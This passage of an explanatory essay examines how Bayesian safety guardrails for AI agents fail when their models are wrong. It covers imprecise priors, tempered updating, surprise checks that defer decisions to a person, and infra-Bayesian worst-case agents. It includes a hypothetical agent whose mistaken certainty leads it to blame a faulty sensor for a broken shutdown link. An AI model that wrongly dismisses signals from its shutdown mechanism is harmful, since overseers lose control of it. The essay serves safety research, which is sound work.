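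With this protection, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 blocks every action at first, including any test the AI might run to show that an action is safe. "Anything" includes the theory that the next action will be a disaster, whatever it is, so before there is any evidence, the upper probability of harm is at least 0.01 for every action. If engineers can supply evidence that favours safety from a particular hazard by a little more than 10 to 1, the upper probability for that hazard drops below the threshold.

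They could also choose an ε below the threshold. With ε at 0.0005, the AI can start work. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 100 then raises the upper probability to 0.048, which is enough to stop it.

Even then, the engineers have to limit what "anything" covers. Suppose a log contains 20 readings that were each equally likely to be high or low. A theory that predicts exactly those readings, followed by a disaster, fits the log about a million times better than the base theory does. If the set includes such theories, the upper probability of disaster rises to 0.998, even with ε at 0.0005. The engineers therefore need to fix the list of hypotheses in advance. The list must include the real hazard, even if the base prior gives that hazard zero probability.

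They also need to know how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Varying the prior does not correct a wrong model of a sensor, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* finds that the influence of outliers depends mainly on the model.

### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied a repair for models that are wrong about the data. They used a version of Bayes' rule with a learning rate, η:

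posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodᵑ

An η of 1 gives the ordinary rule, and an η of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Values in between make the learner treat each observation as weaker evidence.

In their leading example, the learner fits a curve to 100 points, and the right answer is a flat line at zero. About half of the points lie exactly at the origin, and the others are scattered above and below the line. The learner wrongly assumes that the scatter is the same everywhere. The points at the origin then lead ordinary Bayesian learning to prefer wiggly curves that predict badly, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line. In similar experiments, the learner favoured ever more complicated models as the data grew, although the flat line was available and had the lowest KL divergence from the truth. Results like Berk's theorem don't rule this out, because for models of this kind they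 hold only under strong technical conditions that these experiments don't meet.

With η at about 0.4, the learner predicted well. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. In their experiments, it did far better than ordinary Bayesian learning when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. They caution that researchers still need to find out how often real data cause this problem.

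With a lower learning rate, the agent that was certain of its shutdown link would still reach the wrong conclusion, but more slowly. With η at 0.4, five failed tests count as much as two did before, so the agent would put 0.9996 on a faulty sensor after the fifth failure instead of the second. It would still assign probability zero to a broken link. SafeBayes probably wouldn't lower the rate anyway, since it does so only when the posterior fails to concentrate, and this agent's posterior concentrates quickly on the wrong answer.

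Tempering also weakens true warnings. If a hazard has a prior probability of 0.01, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises that probability to 0.50 under the ordinary rule but only to 0.06 with η at 0.4. The method helps a learner that has a good hypothesis available but settles too quickly on a bad one.

### Stopping when nothing fits

Bayes' rule doesn't detect when every hypothesis is wrong, so detecting this requires a separate check. The check calculates how surprising the data are under each hypothesis. If they are too surprising under all of them, the system stops relying on its posterior and hands the decision to a person.

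For the agent with the shutdown link, the check could count failed tests. A faulty sensor fails each test with probability 0.5, so it would fail ten out of ten about once in a thousand times, and a working system would almost never do so. If the designer set the limit at one in a thousand, the tenth failure would trigger an alarm even if nobody had thought of a broken link. The agent itself would by then be almost certain that the sensor was faulty.

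The check has to use a summary, such as the number of failures, because every exact sequence of ten results is equally improbable if the sensor is faulty. It will also give false alarms, since a sensor that really is faulty produces ten failures in a row about once every 2,000 tests.

Al-Labadi and Evans give another reason to check. They study conflict between prior and data, which occurs when the true value lies where the prior gave little probability. When there is such a conflict, a small change to the prior can greatly change the conclusions they examine, which otherwise hardly depend on the exact prior. They therefore recommend checking for conflict before reporting a result.

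These checks assume that a wrong model produces unusual data before it causes harm. That assumption fails for the overconfident learners described earlier, because once they stabilize, their forecasts match their results perfectly. It also fails for a tank that gives no unusual reading before it explodes.

The fallback works only if somebody is paying attention, which the operator in Tempe was not, and knows something the system doesn't. Stopping must also be safe. In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. A car at 45 mph is in such a situation because it cannot simply decline to act.

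### Theories about part of the world

Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem a guardrail that can use partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. This would help because the world an agent models includes the agent itself and other agents that may be just as complicated, and no program of practical size can contain an exact description of all that.

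When the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses, its predictions suffer less than its actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a Bayesian's total loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most a fixed amount. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,024, this amount is 10 bits, however long the agent runs. There is no such guarantee for the agent's actions, and the known results on optimal action by AIXI assume that the true environment has a positive prior.

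Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020, replaces complete theories with partial ones. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that share certain features and may differ in every other way. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It judges each policy by its result under the least favourable member and chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes hypotheses that predict the results of only one recommended action in each situation. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) derives limits on how much an agent with hypotheses of this general kind loses while it learns.

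In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent. In one test, it chooses between two levers, A and B. Its only information is that A pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and B with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process sets new probabilities within these ranges before every pull. The agent always pulls B, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4.

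When the agent learns something, it also records how much it expected to earn, under each distribution, from the events that did not happen. Suppose an alarm had a probability of 0.5 under two distributions, "mild" and "harsh", and without it the agent would have earned 10 under mild and nothing under harsh. After the alarm, the agent adds 0.5 × 10, or 5, to mild's value and 0 to harsh's. Harsh therefore remains the worst case unless the agent expects to earn over 10 more under harsh than under mild after the alarm. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

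In a harder test, one lever gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, pulling the 70 per cent lever could also make the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
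| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The losses imply that the trapped lever had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls. An agent that gives risky worlds a probability of 0.01 then expects 0.6 from the better lever (0.7 − 0.01 × 10) and 0.3 from the other, so it keeps pulling the better one. Only the catastrophe itself would give it strong evidence against this choice. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about as much as it would have by always pulling the poorer lever.

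The Bayesian agent did badly because it gave the risky world a prior probability that was nonzero but far too low. The infra-Bayesian agent's set also included that world. So Aryal and colleagues tested protection against a badly chosen probability, not against a danger that neither agent could represent. Their program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and decisions that don't affect later situations.

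Infra-Bayesianism still requires the real world to satisfy at least one of the agent's partial descriptions. This is a much weaker requirement than having the whole truth among the agent's hypotheses, but a designer can get a partial description wrong too. If lever B's chance of paying out fell to 0.1, the agent would no longer be guaranteed an average of 0.4. It would keep pulling B anyway, because it doesn't use past results to predict the next pull.
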